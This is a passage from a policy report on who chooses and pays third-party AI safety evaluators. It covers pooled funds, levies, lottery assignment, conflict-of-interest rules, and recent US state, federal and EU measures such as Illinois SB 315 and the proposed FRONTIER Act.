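The pool does protect individual evaluators. B's withdrawal reduces their average income from $20 million a year to $14 million, whereas an evaluator that worked only for B would have lost all its income. The administrator is more exposed, because it has to deal with the whole loss and might discourage harsh reports to prevent another withdrawal.

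B could also undermine the lottery by threatening to leave. If half the evaluators are lenient, B has a 50% chance of drawing a lenient one. If it can demand a second draw whenever it dislikes the first, the chance rises to 75%. A voluntary fund could prevent this by having developers commit, before the first draw, to stay for several years, as clothing brands did when they signed the accord.

Under a levy, B still owes $60 million after the harsh report unless it leaves the market, wins in court or persuades lawmakers to change the law. If the law also requires access, B's eight assessments continue. If it requires only payment, B can pay in full and still refuse to let anyone test its unreleased models. The fund could use the money to assess B's public models or B's competitors, but neither would reveal what B was about to release.

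### Could developers capture the fund?

Developers that can't choose their evaluators may try to influence the people who do. If a levy on five companies paid into a fund for evaluators, each company would have a strong interest in who runs the fund, and the companies could afford more lawyers and lobbyists than the fund could. An evaluator that relied on the fund for most of its income might also hesitate to criticize the fund.

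Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on what a job requires, but not vote on who gets it. Even advice could have a large effect, because few people outside the developers understand how the newest models work. Developers could use their advice to steer the fund away from awkward subjects, as tobacco companies did with the research they funded.

Rules can also be too narrow from the start. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. A compulsory fund could pay for many evaluations that are just as narrow.

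This is a good argument for publishing the administrator's decisions and having outsiders set some of the questions. It's a weaker argument for letting developers choose their evaluators directly, since they could then simply pick a lenient one, while influencing a fund would take more effort and leave more evidence.

### Could the fund pay watchdogs too?

The design by Kalkar and colleagues suits evaluators better than watchdogs. A watchdog often can't submit a plan a year ahead, because the most important thing to criticize may not have happened yet. A committee that approved watchdogs' plans would also decide what they could criticize.

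A fund could instead give watchdogs multi-year grants with no conditions on whom they criticize, choosing recipients at random from applicants that meet basic standards. A lottery is easier to defend for watchdogs than for evaluators, because the public benefits from hearing many different critics. But lawmakers might be reluctant to force companies to fund their opponents, and a developer could challenge such a law. Donors with no stake in AI companies would probably be a safer source of money for most watchdogs.

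### Are there enough evaluators for a lottery?

Random assignment worked in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms took the same kinds of measurements. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialized. Suppose a fund has ten evaluators, but only three can assess biological risks. If one of the three has a conflict of interest with the developer and another is too busy, only one is left, and the fund can't choose at random.

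Many evaluators also share people and ideas. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding advisor at Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another evaluation group, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that such overlaps could create a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers think about risk in the same way. If that happened, choosing an evaluator by lottery would not bring in a different perspective.

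A pure lottery would also give a careless evaluator as much work as an excellent one. Kalkar and colleagues avoid this by matching evaluators to jobs and rotating work only among those that qualify. Consortia could also help, with a large auditing firm managing the work and specialists doing the parts that require rare expertise. But an administrator with a lot of discretion over who qualifies could favor friendly evaluators. To reduce that risk, it could set the criteria before it knows who will apply, and draw lots only when several applicants meet them.

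The shortage is partly due to unreliable funding. Few people will set up an evaluation group if its income depends on a single developer or donor, but a levy would guarantee years of work. A fund could start with competitive selection and use lotteries more as the number of evaluators grew. In the meantime, it could assign two groups to some of the most important questions and let them explain where their conclusions differ, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends in its open letter.

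### What if a developer pays but refuses access?

Pooling the money wouldn't stop a developer from using access as leverage. The developer could pay its full share and still give a demanding evaluator an old version of the model, slow answers or too little time.

A voluntary fund could negotiate the terms of access once, for all evaluators. A developer would find it more embarrassing to reject a fund that its competitors had accepted than to turn away one small nonprofit. The fund could also publish how long each developer took to provide what evaluators requested, which would show whether any developer made its critics wait longer.

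Kalkar and colleagues propose going further by letting the evaluator decide what information it needs, with the oversight body checking that the request is proportionate. A developer that objected would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitration authority could then make a final, legally binding decision. They borrow parts of this process from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which platforms can ask to amend researchers' data requests but must propose another way to meet them.

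If the evidence still didn't arrive, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. A developer then couldn't get a favorable verdict by hiding evidence that might count against it. But this would deter developers from withholding evidence only if such a report had consequences, for example if customers or regulators treated it as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could accept an inconclusive report, pay its fee and release the model anyway.

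## Who pays and who chooses under current laws and pledges?

Lawmakers have begun to require outside audits of AI developers, but they have mostly let developers hire the auditors. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and Connecticut also passed laws about evaluators that year, but neither state requires developers to use one. A bill in Congress would go further than these state laws, and the EU has a voluntary code.

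| Measure | Must developers get an outside evaluation? | Who selects and pays | Main independence rules | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly audit | The developer hires the auditor and may pay it | Neither may have a financial interest in the other; pay can't depend on results | Audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | A developer that wants a state-approved evaluator can hire and pay one | Pay at market rates, whatever the result; no operational or management dependence | State criteria due by January 2028 |
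| California AB 1405 | No | No change to who hires or pays | No relationships likely to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state approves up to five evaluators; companies opt in | State approval | Signed in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, yearly audits for large developers, plus assessments at least every six months for very large ones | The developer hires both | Same as Illinois for auditors; a federal license for assessors | Audits start a year after the bill becomes law |
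| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | The developer finds the evaluator | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | The legal duties behind it began in August 2025 |

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2028 they must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. An outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include following its own framework.

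The auditor examines the developer's conduct and doesn't have to test any models. Since the developer writes the framework, an honest auditor might have to report full compliance with a weak one. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can forbid them to take notes or copies, and can require them to do all their reading on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, minus any trade secrets or security-sensitive details, and must describe and justify what it removed. The state's attorney general can also request the report, but the act guarantees only a redacted copy, so the company that hired the auditor decides, within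 limits, what the state can read.

Illinois does charge developers a levy, but to cover the state's cost of administering the act. From 2027, each large developer must pay its share. The state estimates the cost, and a developer that doesn't pay can't legally operate its models in Illinois. Lawmakers could have funded the audits the same way, though they would also have needed somebody to choose the auditors.

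### Rules for evaluators in California and Connecticut

California's two laws deal with evaluators' qualifications and conflicts of interest. Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO can accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses. This should stop a developer from overpaying for a favorable report, but a market rate can also be too low, as it was for pollution audits in Gujarat.

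No developer has to hire an IVO, though some may want to. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the existence of an audit that met the state's standards will count as relevant evidence, though it won't settle the case. The audit doesn't have to be favorable to count, but a developer would presumably prefer not to show a court a harsh one.

The second law has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules of these measures. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law must register from 2029. Registered auditors can't audit their own work, as Arthur Andersen in effect did at Enron. They can't assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a major role in what is being audited. Nobody working on an audit can discuss a job with the company until the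 audit is over. Under this rule, the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would have had to choose between the talks and the project.

AB 1405 also disqualifies auditors who have any tie to the company, including a business relationship, that seems likely to compromise their independence. That could well disqualify Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, from auditing Anthropic. Illinois bans only a "financial interest," which the act doesn't define. An Illinois court might decide that a firm that has a joint business with the developer but owns no shares in it could audit it.

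California's rules still have gaps. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them start negotiating for one the day after they finish. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Auditors must describe any gaps in the access they received, but they give their report to the company, which has no duty under AB 1405 to publish it. Under the law, reasonable payment for an audit isn't a prohibited interest by itself.

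Connecticut's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot program, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, describes a system in which companies volunteer for verification in return for its benefits. Kalkar and colleagues report that one benefit is help in defending civil lawsuits. The audit firm BABL AI reported that the pilot would start in July 2027 under an earlier law, which lawmakers later replaced with similar provisions.

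A voluntary program can build expertise before anyone needs it, but the developers that most need checking are probably the least likely to volunteer. MLex (2026) describes California's laws as a first step toward future audit requirements. If so, the state is writing the rules for auditors before deciding who should hire them.

### What the federal bill would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit on almost the same terms as in Illinois. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an IVO with a federal license. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, which is much harder than judging whether it had followed its own framework.

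The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. It could question staff and inspect systems, and it would have to disclose any serious limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Its findings would therefore have far more force than METR's have at Anthropic.

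The bill also makes leniency risky, because the government would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. In terms of Bolton and colleagues' model of bond ratings, this raises the penalty for getting caught, because an IVO that was lenient with one client could lose the right to work for any client. The threat of losing a license would deter leniency only if officials looked for inadequate safeguards themselves instead of waiting for a disaster.

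To get a license, an IVO would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry." Regulators would have to decide what that means for an organization whose clients are a handful of AI developers. On a strict reading, a specialist that earned all its income from these assessments might not qualify. A large consulting firm with many other clients might qualify more easily, but it would probably also do other work for developers. Regulators could not avoid the problem by having a fund pay the IVOs, because the bill makes each developer retain its own.

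Under the bill, Congress's investigators would report every year on whether IVOs were independent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, and the summary names the Illinois act as one of its targets. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it.

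### The EU code and the voluntary pledges

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models. This testing is closer to what METR and Apollo Research do than the Illinois audit is.

A signatory can skip the outside test if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable, but it means that developers have less of a duty to get tested when evaluators are short of money and staff.

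The political pledges are looser. In the White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could do that by paying a firm it had chosen, as Anthropic pays Accenture, or by giving access to a group that refuses its money, such as METR. The promise to "partner" covers both arrangements, although their conflicts of interest are very different.

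TNW reported that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines. A developer that decides for itself when testing is appropriate can keep this promise while choosing who does the testing, what they test and when.

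### Does Illinois recreate issuer-pays?

Bond issuers chose and paid their raters, and often hid the opinions they disliked. The Illinois act also lets AI developers choose and pay their auditors, but it makes unfavorable opinions harder to hide because a developer has to publish its auditor's report. A developer can still ask several firms for an informal opinion before hiring the one that seems easiest to please, and it can switch auditors every year.

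The act's two conflict rules bar an auditor from owning shares in the developer or earning a bonus for a clean report. But the auditor may still want to be hired again next year, and the act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. It also doesn't clearly ban auditors from consulting for the developers they audit. A firm could earn $2 million for auditing a developer and $20 million for advising it, then argue that it had no financial interest in the developer because it owned no shares. American law has restricted such consulting by the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal.

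So Illinois recreates the issuer-pays model, and its conflict rules aren't enough to prevent that. Adding California's rules would deal with most of the consulting work and job offers, but the auditor would still want to keep the client. Fixing that would require someone other than the developer to hire the auditor, or at least a long contract that the developer couldn't cancel.

The damage may be modest at first, because a developer that gets a bad audit in Illinois can keep selling its models. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer may worry more about embarrassment than about the fine, but it still has less reason to shop for a friendly auditor than many bond issuers had to shop for a friendly rating agency.

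Under the federal bill, developers would have much more to lose. An IVO's warning could get a model that earns billions of dollars suspended, so a developer would have a strong reason to hire an IVO that rarely gave warnings. The same danger appears in Opp and colleagues' model of bond ratings. Licensing would partly counteract it. But if lawmakers want outside findings to have serious consequences, they have more reason to take the choice of evaluator away from developers.

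### Should developers keep the choice?

The first argument for letting developers choose is speed. Under the federal bill, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable IVO got its license. Creating a body to assign the IVOs would take longer still, and the body might never be created, as happened with the proposed board to assign bond raters. If audits have to start in 2028, letting developers hire an IVO themselves is the simplest way to meet the deadline.

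Developers also know which skills an evaluation of their systems requires. An official with little technical background might choose a team that knows cybersecurity well but has never studied how a model is trained. A government that chose the evaluators could favor its political allies, or pick people who would be lenient with companies it wanted to succeed.

Competition seems to be the argument that IVO supporters care about most. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom presents IVOs as a way to regulate technology that changes too fast for ordinary rules. Both SB 813 and the federal bill would have each IVO propose its own tests and methods. If one IVO found a better way to detect a scheming model, developers could hire it without waiting for the government to update a standard.

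That works if developers want the most accurate evaluator. A developer that would rather have a favorable report can use the same freedom to find an IVO whose tests its model happens to pass, without anyone being dishonest. The federal bill would set a minimum standard by making officials approve each IVO's methods, but developers could still choose whichever approved method suited them best. Some in the industry dislike close scrutiny. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

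Kalkar and colleagues add that developers already influence what evaluators look for. The Illinois act and the federal bill concentrate on catastrophes. So does a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. More common problems, such as a biased tool for screening job applicants, get less attention. If a developer also chooses the evaluator, it can influence both what is evaluated and who evaluates it.

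The arguments about speed and expertise don't require giving developers a free choice. Suppose officials list four qualified evaluators for a job, two strict and two lenient, and the developer can tell which is which. If the developer chooses freely, it can always get a lenient one. If officials draw a name at random, its chance of getting a lenient one is 50%. If the developer can first strike one name, that chance rises to about 67%, but the developer can also use the strike to exclude an evaluator that lacks the right skills or works closely with a competitor. Requiring a documented reason for the strike, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest for objections to an evaluator, would bring the chance back toward 50%.
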